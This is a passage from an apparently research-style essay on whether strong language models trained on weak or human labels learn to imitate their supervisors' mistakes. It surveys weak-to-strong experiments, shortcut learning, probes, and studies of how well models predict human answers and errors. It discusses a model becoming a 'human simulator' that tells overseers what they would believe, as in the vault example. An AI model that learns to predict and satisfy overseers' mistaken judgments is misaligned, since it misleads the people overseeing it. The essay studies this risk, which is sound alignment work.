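A supervisor can be hard to imitate because the simulator takes a long description (large $C$) or because even a good simulator often mispredicts it (large $d$). Imitation saliency could involve both. A model pretrained on human writing may need only a small change to start predicting people, and it may predict them accurately, so both $C$ and $d$ would be small. Both may be larger for a small network's mistakes. If the description is 100 times shorter and $d$ falls from 19% to 5%, the number of labels needed falls from 490,000 to 230.

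If $C$ is zero or negative, the simulator is ahead from the first informative label. When the supervisor's mistakes are random, the simulator can't predict them any better than the truthful rule does, so $d$ equals $e$ and it never overtakes the truthful rule.

The calculation also assumes that the student knows every correct answer. If it doesn't, $e$ should be the rate at which the student's own best answer differs from the label. This rate is often higher than the supervisor's error rate, because the student is sometimes wrong where the supervisor is right. A higher rate (up to one half) gives the simulator a larger advantage per label, so a student that is unsure of the truth learns to imitate the supervisor more easily.

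Collecting more labels eventually does harm in this setting, although it usually helps in machine learning. EleutherAI tried to keep the student closer to its initial bias by relabelling the training data with the student's own answers and training a fresh copy on them. They expected that after many rounds a student might settle on whatever function was most salient to it, whether or not that function was related to the task. Two rounds brought no consistent improvement.

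### Where real training departs from the formula

Marty and colleagues tested a very similar formula on small image classifiers. In their version, a learner picks the rule that minimises description length plus the number of examples times the excess loss per example. The networks classified handwritten digits as smaller or greater than 5. Each image also had a colour and a watermark, and the researchers controlled how well each predicted the label.

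In one of their two setups, the digit's shape was a fairly simple guide to the label. The watermarks were a better guide, but using them meant memorising arbitrary patterns. The networks relied on shape at intermediate amounts of data and switched to the watermarks when they had more. Marty and colleagues could delay the switch by adding patterns, which in effect raised $C$. Across all their configurations, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

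Their setup resembles a student that starts with the truth and later learns to simulate its supervisor. The results are good evidence that networks can make this kind of switch, but these networks started from random weights, so we can infer little about when a pretrained language model would switch. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes complex rules shorter to describe before fine-tuning begins. They have robust rules in mind, but the same reasoning applies to a human simulator if a model learns how people answer from its pretraining data.

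Under the formula, the student switches behaviour almost at once, but the networks Marty and colleagues studied changed gradually and used a mixture of features around the switching point. A language model could likewise learn to copy its supervisor's most predictable mistakes long before it copies the rest. This partial simulator has a shorter description than a complete one, so the model can learn it from fewer labels. Error agreement should therefore rise gradually.

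Burns and colleagues saw something like this during fine-tuning. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy measured against the correct answers often rose at first, then fell before it had finished one pass through the weak labels. On the language tasks, stopping at peak accuracy would have given a PGR 15 percentage points higher than at the end of training, though finding that peak requires the correct answers. This fits the formula, but other side effects of fine-tuning could also lower accuracy, so the pattern alone doesn't prove that the student switched to imitating its supervisor.

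Evidence also builds up more slowly in real training than in the formula. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on several artificial tasks. In one, the network sees balls drawn from one of a fixed set of urns and has to predict the next ball. It can estimate the mix of balls from the draws so far, which works for any urn, or it can memorise the training urns and work out which one it is facing. Memorising fits the training data better but is more complicated. With a moderate number of urns, the networks first estimated and later memorised. Wurgaft and colleagues describe the log odds of memorising over estimating as:

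$$\eta=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\Delta K^{\beta}$$

$N$ is the amount of training, $\Delta L$ is memorising's advantage in prediction, and $\Delta K^{\beta}$ is the penalty for its extra complexity. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ come from fitting the formula to the networks' behaviour, and the fitted formula matches that behaviour closely. The exponent $1-\alpha$ makes evidence grow more slowly than the amount of training. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, four times as much training would bring twice the evidence. A simulator with a hundred times the complexity penalty would then need 10,000 times as much training to be favoured, compared with 100 times under the simpler formula.

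Wider networks also had a smaller complexity penalty in these experiments and memorised more. On its own, this suggests that larger students should copy their supervisors more readily, yet in OpenAI's experiments larger students copied fewer mistakes. The findings are compatible because OpenAI's larger students also had more pretraining, which may have made the truth so much easier to learn that it outweighed the smaller penalty.

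The training procedure also affects which behaviour is easier to learn. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that networks trained on coloured digits learned the colour quickly and the shape later. Smaller batches, which make each training step noisier, reduced the networks' reliance on colour. The crossover formula does not include batch size, so two students with the same data and initial bias could behave differently in ways the formula does not predict.

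The formula also assumes that the student can represent its supervisor. A 2025 blog post with the same title as the OpenAI paper, *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, gives a counterexample. Suppose the weak model assigns equal probability to two hypotheses, that a coin always lands heads and that it always lands tails. If its labels are sampled separately for each flip, they look like fair coin tosses. A stronger model might contain both hypotheses but not the hypothesis of a fair coin, in which case it could not imitate the weak model's labels and $C$ would be infinite. The post compares this to emulating an old video game console, which takes a much more powerful computer than the console itself. A large model may have a milder form of this trouble with a small network's mistakes, but a language model probably has much less trouble representing people, because their answers fill its training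 data.

### Which features networks prefer

Research on shortcut learning has studied a similar competition for years. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the training labels but isn't what the task is about, such as water in the background of photographs labeled "water bird". *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it.

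Researchers generated data with two hidden features and made one more available by increasing its scale in the input. When both features matched the label 90% of the time, networks relied more on the more available one. With a large enough difference in scale, they did so even when it was less predictive. Linear models had little of this bias, but adding a single nonlinear layer produced it. In images where the features were the colours of two shapes, a classifier also relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when the smaller shape's colour predicted the label better.

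Simplicity also makes a behaviour easier to learn. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) gave networks several cues that predicted the label equally well. The networks tended to rely on simple cues, such as colour and, in photographs of faces, ethnicity. Their explanation is that far more parameter settings implement a simple cue than a complicated one, so training is more likely to arrive at a setting that implements a simple cue.

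More recent work supports the link between availability and preference on realistic data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that, in one dataset of bird photographs and one of celebrity faces, the labels that networks learned had higher measured availability than the true labels. The researchers identified these shortcut labels by inspecting the networks' predictions, so the result explains the networks' preference after the fact but doesn't show that anyone could have predicted it.

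*Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) uses description length to compare the shortcuts language models learn in reading comprehension. In two datasets, relying on the answer's position in the passage was generally the easiest of three shortcuts to learn. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) builds on work by Lovering and colleagues, who found that two quantities predict how much a fine-tuned model will use a feature: how extractable the feature is after pretraining, and how much evidence the fine-tuning data gives for it. These quantities are close to the two sides of the crossover formula.

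In a typical shortcut problem, the unwanted feature is easy to extract, but the right one predicts the labels better. In weak-to-strong training, the unwanted feature is the better predictor. The supervisor's answer predicts the labels perfectly because it is the label, while the truth predicts them only as often as the supervisor is right. A student that beats its supervisor has therefore relied on the less predictive feature, probably because that feature is easier to extract. The same bias toward easily extracted features that causes trouble in image classification makes weak-to-strong generalization possible. If a model can extract a human's answer as easily as the truth, the truth loses this advantage, and the human's answer still predicts the labels better.

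### Making the correct answer more salient

Burns and colleagues used linear probes to see how salient the correct answers were to their strong students. They averaged the results over a subset of the language tasks:

| What they did with the strong model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained a linear probe on correct labels | 72% |
| Fine-tuned the model on weak labels, then trained a linear probe on correct labels | 78% |
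| Fine-tuned the whole model on correct labels | 82% |

The gap between 72% and 82% means that the model's final activations don't represent the correct answers in a fully linear way. Fine-tuning on weak labels closed 60% of that gap, bringing the probe to 78%. This was noticeably better than the fine-tuned student's own accuracy, so training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the student's activations than from its output. Someone supervising a superhuman model couldn't use this probe directly, because training it requires correct labels.

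A probe trained on weak labels avoids that problem, and in principle it is less able than a whole network to copy the supervisor's mistakes. EleutherAI trained such probes on activations from the middle layer of Llama 3. It also used the probes to relabel the training data and to remove examples where the probe's prediction differed strongly from the label. These methods all worked poorly compared with ordinary weak-to-strong training, although the probes occasionally beat the student on individual datasets.

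Burns and colleagues raised salience more successfully with generative fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict text related to the task before it gets any labels. For reward modelling, they used the conversations and candidate responses from the ChatGPT comparison data but left out which responses people had preferred. This raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even measured against a ceiling model that had received the same extra training. Also stopping training at the ideal moment, which again requires an answer key, brought PGR to roughly 30–40%. Some of the responses came from people or stronger models, so the text may have contained hints about what a good response looks like.

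None of these experiments measured the salience of the simulator. Burns and colleagues trained some probes on weak labels too, but scored them against the correct answers, which doesn't show how well a probe can predict the supervisor's mistakes. An intervention that makes the truth more salient could also make the supervisor's answers more salient. Generative fine-tuning on human conversations probably does little to help the student predict a supervisor that is a small network. But if the supervisor is human, the student might learn about both the task and the person judging it from the same text, so the gain in PGR could be smaller.

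The closest measurements are of how models represent problem difficulty. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes on 60 models and found that the probes could predict how hard people find a problem, with a correlation of about 0.88 on questions from a mathematics competition. These predictions were more accurate for larger models. The probes were much less accurate at predicting difficulty estimates based on language models' performance, and improved little with model size. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports a similar difference, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success rate.

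Difficulty for people is therefore highly salient on the linear measure, more so than the model's own chance of success. A model that represents both the right answer to a yes-or-no question and the fact that most people get it wrong has enough information to give the human answer. But a difficulty score only ranks questions from easier to harder. It doesn't show where most people start getting them wrong or, when a question has more than two possible answers, which wrong answer they choose.

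## How well language models predict human answers and human mistakes

A human simulator, meaning a student that copies human mistakes, has to predict which questions a particular judge or pool of judges will get wrong, and what they will answer instead, when the work is too hard for them. Most studies of how well language models predict people test whether a model can predict how a whole population will divide on a question, or what one individual will answer. A model could do well at one of these three tasks and badly at another, so each needs its own evidence.

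Pretraining should give a model at least some ability to predict human answers and mistakes. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, argue that a good predictor of human text can't model only the author, because what people write depends on their surroundings. They compare a model's training text to camera footage. To predict the footage, the model has to represent both the world in front of the camera and how the camera records it. If they are right, a pretrained model learns something about what is true and about how people come to write what they write, though the argument doesn't establish how accurate either kind of knowledge is.

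### How a population answers

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets of human answers, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and risky choices, and tested 45 models on them. The model has to predict what share of a group picks each option. If $P$ is the human distribution, $Q$ the model's prediction and $U$ an even split among the options, the score is:

$$S = 100\left(1-\frac{\text{TVD}(P,Q)}{\text{TVD}(P,U)}\right)$$

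TVD, or total variation distance, is the share of answers that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose 70% of people pick A and 30% pick B. An even split is off by 20 percentage points. A model that predicts 62% for A is off by 8, so it scores 60. (In practice Hu and colleagues divide by the average distance across a whole dataset, because the formula breaks down when people really do split evenly.)

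The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80. Most of the models scored below 20, and ten did worse than predicting an even split. These models date from early 2025 or before, and scores rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, so current models would probably do better. In a small sample of eight models, the score also correlated at 0.94 with results on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning. This suggests that the models that know most also predict people best, as the first premise requires.

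On SimBench, the models were best at predicting stated opinions and worse at predicting choices. On conspiracy beliefs, even the strongest models often did worse than a guess that splits people evenly among the possible answers. This is a bad sign for the premise, because these are false beliefs that many people share. SimBench also includes some factual questions, but its overall score combines them with opinion questions, so it doesn't show how well the models predicted people's errors.

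Fine-tuning a language model on human choices can make it better at predicting them. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 participants made over ten million choices. The resulting model, Centaur, reads a description of the experiment and what the participant has done so far, then predicts the next choice. On participants held out of training, its average negative log-likelihood was 0.44, which corresponds to giving the participant's actual choice a typical probability of about 64%. The figures were 0.58 (about 56%) for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 (about 57%) for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments.

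Llama came close to the specialised models before training on any of this data. Fine-tuning then added adjustable parameters equal to only 0.15% of the original model's. Both facts suggest that pretraining had already taught Llama much of what it needed to predict people's choices, although the fine-tuning still used millions of those choices.

Centaur also predicted people's responses better than Llama did in experiments outside its training set, including one on logical reasoning, a subject Binz and colleagues had deliberately excluded from training. The reasoning experiment is the most relevant to predicting an overseer's mistakes because its questions have right answers. But log-likelihood combines people's right and wrong answers into one score, and a model can improve that score by predicting either kind better.

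Critics doubt that Centaur predicts people by modelling how they think. Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which it best matched human behaviour and removed the instructions, or replaced them with an instruction to always choose the letter J. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four. It beat them on two even when the input contained only the participant's past choices. Its predictions got worse in all these conditions, so it was using the missing information. But part of its success comes from patterns in the sequence of choices, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate. This matters less here than it does for a theory of the mind, because a student model could copy a labeller's habits just as harmfully without understanding them.

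In one simulation, Centaur took the role of participants who had to predict the moves of either people or an artificial player with matched statistics. It predicted people correctly 64% of the time and the artificial player 35% of the time. This looks like a small example of the first two premises of imitation saliency, but Centaur may have copied a human weakness, because the human participants had shown the same difference and Centaur was trained to behave like them.

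### One person's answer

A "digital twin" is a language model that is given detailed information about one person and then answers new questions as that person would. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) describes simulations of 1,052 Americans and compares their accuracy with how consistently the same people answered two weeks apart. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) gives the results on the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey. Twins built from interviews reached 83% of people's own consistency, and adding survey answers raised this to 86%. But a model given only demographic facts, such as age and education, reached 74%.

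Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran a harder test. They made a digital twin of each person by giving GPT-4.1 that person's answers to more than 500 questions, then invited the same people to 19 new preregistered studies with 164 outcomes. Accuracy is one minus the average distance between the person's answer and the twin's, as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 0.833. The correlation measures how well the twins ranked people on each outcome.

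| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None, with answers chosen at random | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None, with answers from the model | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Most of the accuracy above chance came from predicting how people answer in general. Adding the 500 answers to the demographic facts barely improved accuracy, though it did improve the ranking. Peng and colleagues tried other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and the highest correlation they found was 0.232. The twins' answers also varied less than the human answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average they were closer to the model's generic answer than to the real person's answer.

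Other recent tests had similar results. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used a Dutch survey panel and found that personal histories helped a model match the distribution of answers, but its ability to predict individuals remained limited. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about personality questionnaires, where a model can have a low average error just by predicting answers that are typical of people in general.

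### Mistakes that people share

These results support an objection to the first premise. If models predict averages fairly well and individuals poorly, a student may not be able to predict a particular overseer's mistakes, which it would have to do to learn to copy them.

A student rarely needs to know who labelled an example to predict its label. Suppose a pool of labellers answers yes-or-no questions and gets 20% of them wrong. All the mistakes fall on a quarter of the questions, where 80% of labellers give the wrong answer. A student that always predicts the majority's answer mispredicts only 5% of the labels, without knowing who gave each one. In the earlier crossover calculation, a simulator with a 5% error rate could overtake the truthful rule after about 230 labels, but it never did when the mistakes were random.

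Taking a majority vote among labellers reduces scattered mistakes, which a student model couldn't have learned, but it makes shared mistakes more consistent and so easier to copy. With three labellers voting independently, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time on a question that 20% of labellers get wrong, but about 90% of the time on a question that 80% get wrong.

The correlation of 0.197 is therefore weak evidence about a human simulator. Peng and colleagues calculated it across people for each outcome, so it measures how well the twins capture differences between respondents. A simulator of a labelling pool has to predict which questions people get wrong. Individual differences would matter more if one expert supplied all the labels, but fine-tuning on those labels would also provide much more evidence about that expert's habits.

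Whether the reply works depends on how much of people's error is systematic, and in school mathematics much of it is. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this finding to BUGGY, an early program by Brown and Burton that diagnosed pupils' arithmetic errors. For example, a pupil who always takes the smaller digit from the larger will answer 26 to 52 − 38 and make the same mistake on many other subtractions. Researchers have catalogued such errors in enough detail that *LLM-based Cognitive Models of Students with Misconceptions* (2024) could use common mistakes in secondary-school algebra to train language models.

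### Which questions people get wrong

Exams offer a more direct test because test developers record how real candidates did on each question. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked more than 20 models to estimate the difficulty of questions from the US medical licensing exam, Cambridge English reading tests and the SAT, a US college admission test. The prompts included each question's correct answer. Li and colleagues compared the models' difficulty rankings with the human ranking, using a correlation in which 1 is a perfect match.

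The average was 0.28. GPT-4.1 scored highest at 0.44, while GPT-5, a stronger model, scored 0.34. The models' estimates agreed more with one another than with the human results, and the advanced models underestimated how hard candidates found the questions. The average was highest for SAT mathematics (0.41) and lowest for the medical exam (0.13), but this comparison is rough because the datasets record difficulty in different ways.

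Asking a model to estimate difficulty as a weak, average or strong student gave erratic results for any single level. Averaging the estimates over all the levels helped more, raising GPT-5's correlation from 0.34 to 0.47 and GPT-4.1's to 0.51. Models were also poor at imitating a weak student when they took the exam themselves, and still solved questions that real students get wrong.

These correlations are far below the 0.88 that Lugoloobi and Russell got from linear probes on competition mathematics. The two studies used different questions, and only the probes were trained on human difficulty data. Still, the gap suggests that a model's activations may contain more information about how hard humans find a question than prompting elicits. If so, prompting is a poor way to rule out a human simulator, because fine-tuning on human labels can use information that prompting misses.

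Predicting which wrong answer a person will give is harder than ranking questions, and prompted models have trouble sustaining a mistake. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) tested seven models with 4 to 120 billion parameters, each instructed to play students with a specific misconception. Real students often hold on to a misconception when a tutor's feedback doesn't address it, but the models tended to drop it after any correction and work out the right answer. *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (2025) cites earlier work in which models were much worse at identifying reasoning based on a misconception than at identifying correct reasoning.

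*Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) summarises research in which fine-tuning substantially improved simulated students, and *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) describes many studies that fine-tune language models to predict students' errors, especially in mathematics. Results from fine-tuning are more relevant to imitation saliency than results from prompting, because a weak-to-strong student also learns from labels and not from an instruction to play a part.

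### Simulated people who know too much

Simulated people also tend to be too accurate. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) had language models play participants in a classic study of group estimates. With the newer GPT models, most simulated participants gave exactly the right figure for obscure quantities such as the melting point of aluminium. Earlier models didn't do this, so the paper suggests the cause may be later training to make models truthful. Greater size may also have contributed, since the newer models differed in more than one way.

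The digital twins that Peng and colleagues built tended to show perfect knowledge on questions with objective answers, even though each twin's prompt included the cognitive test results of the person it imitated. Critics whose findings Science (2025) reported say that Centaur, even after training on millions of human choices, recalls more digits than people do and reacts faster than people can.

A similar distortion appears when models predict people's decisions. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared several leading models' predictions with a large dataset of human choices. The models predicted more rational choices than people made, and their predictions matched what people expect of others better than what people actually do.

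If a fine-tuned student kept this tendency to predict an overseer wiser than the real one, it would reproduce fewer of the real overseer's mistakes, which would be partly good. But the labels could correct the distortion, because training penalises the student for expecting the right answer wherever the overseer made a predictable mistake.

The twins' errors also depended on how well known the experiment was. In a classic experiment, they showed a strong default effect, a preference for whichever option is already selected, but not in a new one that Peng and colleagues designed. This is probably because the training text describes the classic result. Some apparent ability to predict human error may therefore be memory of published findings, which would help much less on a new kind of task.

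### What later training does to simulation

Most of these studies used models already trained to be helpful assistants. A base model might simulate people better because it hasn't been trained to give good answers rather than typical ones.

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared how well 120 pairs of models, each a base model and its chat-tuned counterpart, predicted 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated matrix games. The researchers gave each model the game transcripts and measured the probability it assigned to the player's possible decisions. In each type of game, the model in a pair whose probabilities correlated better with what people did won the comparison. After the researchers dropped comparisons in which the measurements were unreliable or neither model predicted people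 well, the base model won 213 comparisons and the chat model won 22.

Prompt format explains little of this. When both models received the same plain text, base models still won by about five to one. They also won 105 of 108 comparisons when the prompt asked the models to predict what a human would do. These counts don't show how large the differences were.

The order reversed in simpler settings, where chat models won by about four to one on matrix games played only once and about two to one on choices between lotteries. Shapira and colleagues think chat training moves predictions towards what people ought to do. That helps when people behave roughly as theory recommends, but hurts when they bluff, retaliate or respond to how an opponent has treated them.

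*SimBench* found a related split when it compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where most people agree. The benefit shrank as people disagreed more, and on the most divisive questions the base model was better. The benefit may not extend to mistakes that nearly everyone makes, even though these are also a kind of agreement, because the answer most people agree on is presumably sensible for most questions. *SimBench* doesn't report separate results for questions where the majority is wrong.

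Having models reason more before answering has done little to improve their predictions of people. In *SimBench*, a reasoning budget lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 40.80 to 39.46, while more reasoning effort raised o4-mini's from 27.77 to 28.99. *OmniSimulator* (2026) found little or no consistent benefit when Qwen3 models reasoned before predicting users' behaviour. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 with reasoning still failed to reproduce where people click, and matched their multiple-choice answers less well than the older GPT-4.1. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that reasoning models had an advantage over non-reasoning models on one benchmark of inferring what others think, but did worse in every pairing on another.

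*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) raises the possible explanation that, in operations management experiments, explicit reasoning can push a model towards a decision rule that people don't follow. If so, reasoning may widen the gap between a model's best answer and its prediction of a human's answer, because it helps the model find the truth but doesn't make people much easier to predict.

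These comparisons show that a chat model's failure to act like a person is weak evidence about what the underlying pretrained model could learn to predict. But they all involve models responding to prompts, so they don't show whether a model trained on human judgments gives the human answer when nobody asks for it.

### Other people's beliefs inside a model

A human simulator also has to keep what a person believes separate from what is true. Psychologists test this in children with false-belief stories. In one story, Anna puts her chocolate in a drawer and leaves, and someone moves it to a cupboard while she is away. The reader knows the chocolate was moved but Anna doesn't, so she will look in the drawer.

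*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) reports tests of Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B on stories of this kind. Linear probes on the models' attention heads, components that pass information between parts of the text, could read the character's belief and the all-knowing reader's belief separately. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, says the effect extended to tasks other than the one used to train the probes, which suggests that the models' behaviour depends on these representations. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports a similar result for a model given video of a simple two-dimensional world, where many attention heads encoded what the protagonist believed.

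The vault example is also a false-belief story, since the owner wrongly believes the diamond is safe. So even fairly small models have a basic version of what a human simulator needs for that case.

In these stories, the truth was also more salient than another person's mistake, if salience is measured by linear readability. In the Mistral and DeepSeek models, probes generally decoded the all-knowing view better than the character's. The overview adds that the representation of the true state stayed fairly stable when the wording of the prompt changed, while the representation of the character's belief shifted even with changes that shouldn't matter. However, those models are small and old by current standards, and the stories state the truth outright, so the models don't have to work it out.

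False-belief stories test whether a model can predict mistakes caused by missing information, but not those caused by bad reasoning. Anna is wrong because she didn't see the chocolate move, and anyone who knows what she saw can predict her mistake. A mathematician who accepts a flawed proof may have read every line of it, so to predict that mistake, a model has to know which step she will fail to check.

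### Experts judging work above their level

An overseer of superhuman work is in the mathematician's position or a worse one. The participants in the studies above were survey respondents, players of simple games, students and exam candidates. They answered questions within the normal human range, and other people had often written down both the right answers and the usual mistakes. The medical exam was the closest to expert work, and GPT-5's ranking of difficulty correlated with the human ranking at only 0.36. Even that exam tested how well candidates answer questions themselves, whereas an overseer judges someone else's answer and any explanation that comes with it.

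None of these studies measured how well a model predicts the errors of experts judging work they couldn't have done. The model's accuracy would depend partly on what it learned in pretraining. If it mostly stores known human errors, its predictions will be poor on work that no person has judged before, because its training text contains no record of the mistakes people make on it. If it has learned more generally how people read, check and lose track of an argument, it could apply that knowledge to unfamiliar work.

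The overseers' own behaviour matters just as much. Experts who can't follow a piece of work might guess, and then no student model could predict their errors. Or they might judge the work by what they can still assess, such as whether the code passes its tests or the summary reads well. Their verdicts could then become easier to predict as the work gets harder, because they would depend on so few features of the work.

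## How well large models predict the mistakes of small ones

In OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did. Burns and colleagues found this surprising because they had trained every student to match the supervisor's answers, and a larger network has more capacity to fit the errors in its labels. They also hadn't stopped training early for this comparison. The result is the main evidence for the second premise of imitation saliency, that pretrained models predict a small network's answers badly. But the larger models may have copied fewer mistakes just because they knew more of the right answers.

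### What error agreement measures

Burns and colleagues counted how often the student and the supervisor gave the same answer to a test question. They also made separate counts for the questions the supervisor got right and the ones it got wrong. If $a$ is the supervisor's accuracy, overall agreement is:

$$A = a\,A_{\text{right}} + (1-a)\,A_{\text{wrong}}$$

Here $A_{\text{right}}$ is the share of the supervisor's correct answers that the student also gives, and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ is the error agreement.

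With naive fine-tuning, overall agreement was high on all the tasks and often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy. A student that copied no mistakes could agree with the supervisor only where the supervisor was right, so its agreement couldn't exceed $a$. Anything above that has to come from shared mistakes. These invented figures, for a supervisor that gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, show how agreement can stay above that level while larger students copy less:

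| | Smaller student | Larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Matches among the supervisor's 70 correct answers | 66 | 68 |
| Matches among its 30 mistakes | 18 | 12 |
| Overall agreement | 84% | 80% |
| Student's accuracy | 78% | 86% |

On yes-or-no questions, error agreement is one minus the student's accuracy on the questions the supervisor got wrong. A student that knows more will therefore score lower, even if it could predict the supervisor perfectly. Burns and colleagues saw the same trend in the probabilities the students gave, but those also depend on how well a student knows the truth.

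In the crossover calculation, the simulator's extra description length, $C$, is higher if the small network's mistakes are hard to describe, and also if pretraining has made the truth easy to describe. Only the difficulty of describing the mistakes supports the second premise. If larger students copied less because they knew more, that knowledge would also help them resist a human supervisor's mistakes, and the experiment would give less reason to expect a superhuman model to copy those mistakes.

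Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have a hard time fitting a smaller model's errors, at least when fine-tuning data is fairly limited.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports experiments in which student language models learned from a teacher model's outputs on 8 billion to 512 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A student larger than its teacher outperformed it only while the data was limited. With enough tokens, the student's loss rose again until it matched the teacher's. The proposed explanation is that a larger network can represent what the smaller one computes, and enough examples of the teacher's outputs rule out almost everything else it could learn.

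A large model can learn to reproduce a small one, including its mistakes. The second premise can therefore only be a claim about how much data this takes, and a fine-tuning set of yes-or-no labels contains far less information than billions of tokens. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which the number of examples the teacher labels affects the outcome even when the student is larger than the teacher, though the student's size then matters too.

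The closest thing to a replication is *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025). It paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, using 15 of the original language tasks and a version of the confidence loss. Where the supervisor was wrong and the strong ceiling was right, the students answered correctly 71.9% of the time. If each question had two possible answers, as in the original study, the students copied the supervisor's mistake in the other 28% or so of cases.

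Plain training would probably give a figure higher than 28%, since the confidence loss discourages copying. The 28% also excludes questions that even the ceiling model got wrong, where a student has little knowledge of its own that could contradict the label. The students, at 7 to 9 billion parameters, are too close in size to test whether larger ones copy less.

Goel and colleagues also noticed that the students reverted more often to the answers they would have given before training when the questions were outside the training set. A student would do this if it had memorised some of the wrong labels without learning what the supervisor's mistakes had in common.

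### Why networks are hard to copy

Researchers knew before 2023 that one network often fails to copy another. In knowledge distillation, developers train a student model on a teacher model's output probabilities, usually to get a small model that behaves like a large one. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) measured fidelity, meaning how often the student's answers on new inputs matched the teacher's.

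In the first, easy case, the teacher was a small network trained to read handwritten digits from only 200 examples, and it was about 85% accurate. An identical student, trained on the teacher's answers to hundreds of thousands of images, gave the same answer as the teacher on over 99% of test images. A student can therefore copy a small network's mistakes almost perfectly if the network is simple enough and the student sees enough of its answers.

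On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the same approach failed. The teacher and student again had the same architecture, so the student had enough capacity to copy the teacher, but it agreed with the teacher less than 80% of the time even with the largest set of training images. When data was scarce, the student was more accurate than the teacher, and it lost that advantage as more data brought it closer to the teacher. Weak-to-strong training has the same trade-off between copying the teacher and outperforming it.

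Stanton and colleagues traced most of the problem to optimization, the search for good parameters during training. Some parameters would have made the student a perfect copy of the teacher, but ordinary training couldn't find them when it started too far away. In a test on a smaller network, they trained the student for 5,000 passes through the data, at least ten times the usual number, and it still matched the teacher on only 83.3% of the images it had trained on. They then started the student from a blend of random parameters and the teacher's own. Training still ended far from the teacher when the blend was 25% teacher, but at 37.5%, agreement on the training images came close to 100%.

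They also compared each student with a second student that had learned from a different teacher. The second student often agreed with the first student's teacher nearly as much as the first student did. Much of the agreement in distillation therefore comes from two networks being right about the same things, so high agreement alone is poor evidence that anything passed from teacher to student.

Burns and colleagues cite this work as a related observation. It shows that a network's answers can be hard to copy exactly, but the imitation saliency argument also requires that a person's answers be easier to copy. Stanton and colleagues did not test human teachers, and a network trained on one person's answers might copy them just as imperfectly. Most of their students were also image classifiers without pretraining, and pretraining might have helped them predict either kind of teacher.

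Newer distillation research suggests that students do pick up their teacher's mistakes when they see them. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained more than 4,000 models on images, sound and text. They compared each student with two controls that started from the same parameters. One control learned without a teacher, and the other had a "teacher" that gave every answer the same probability. They counted a student's agreement with its teacher as transfer only where it exceeded that of both controls.

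Transfer was often tiny, and the uninformative teacher frequently produced the most accurate student. But where transfer was substantial, it tended to raise agreement on the teacher's mistakes more than on its correct answers. The clearest case was on TinyImageNet, another photograph dataset. Learning from standard teachers raised error agreement by about 0.2 percentage points over the better control, while learning from teachers trained on randomly altered images raised it by about 12 points.

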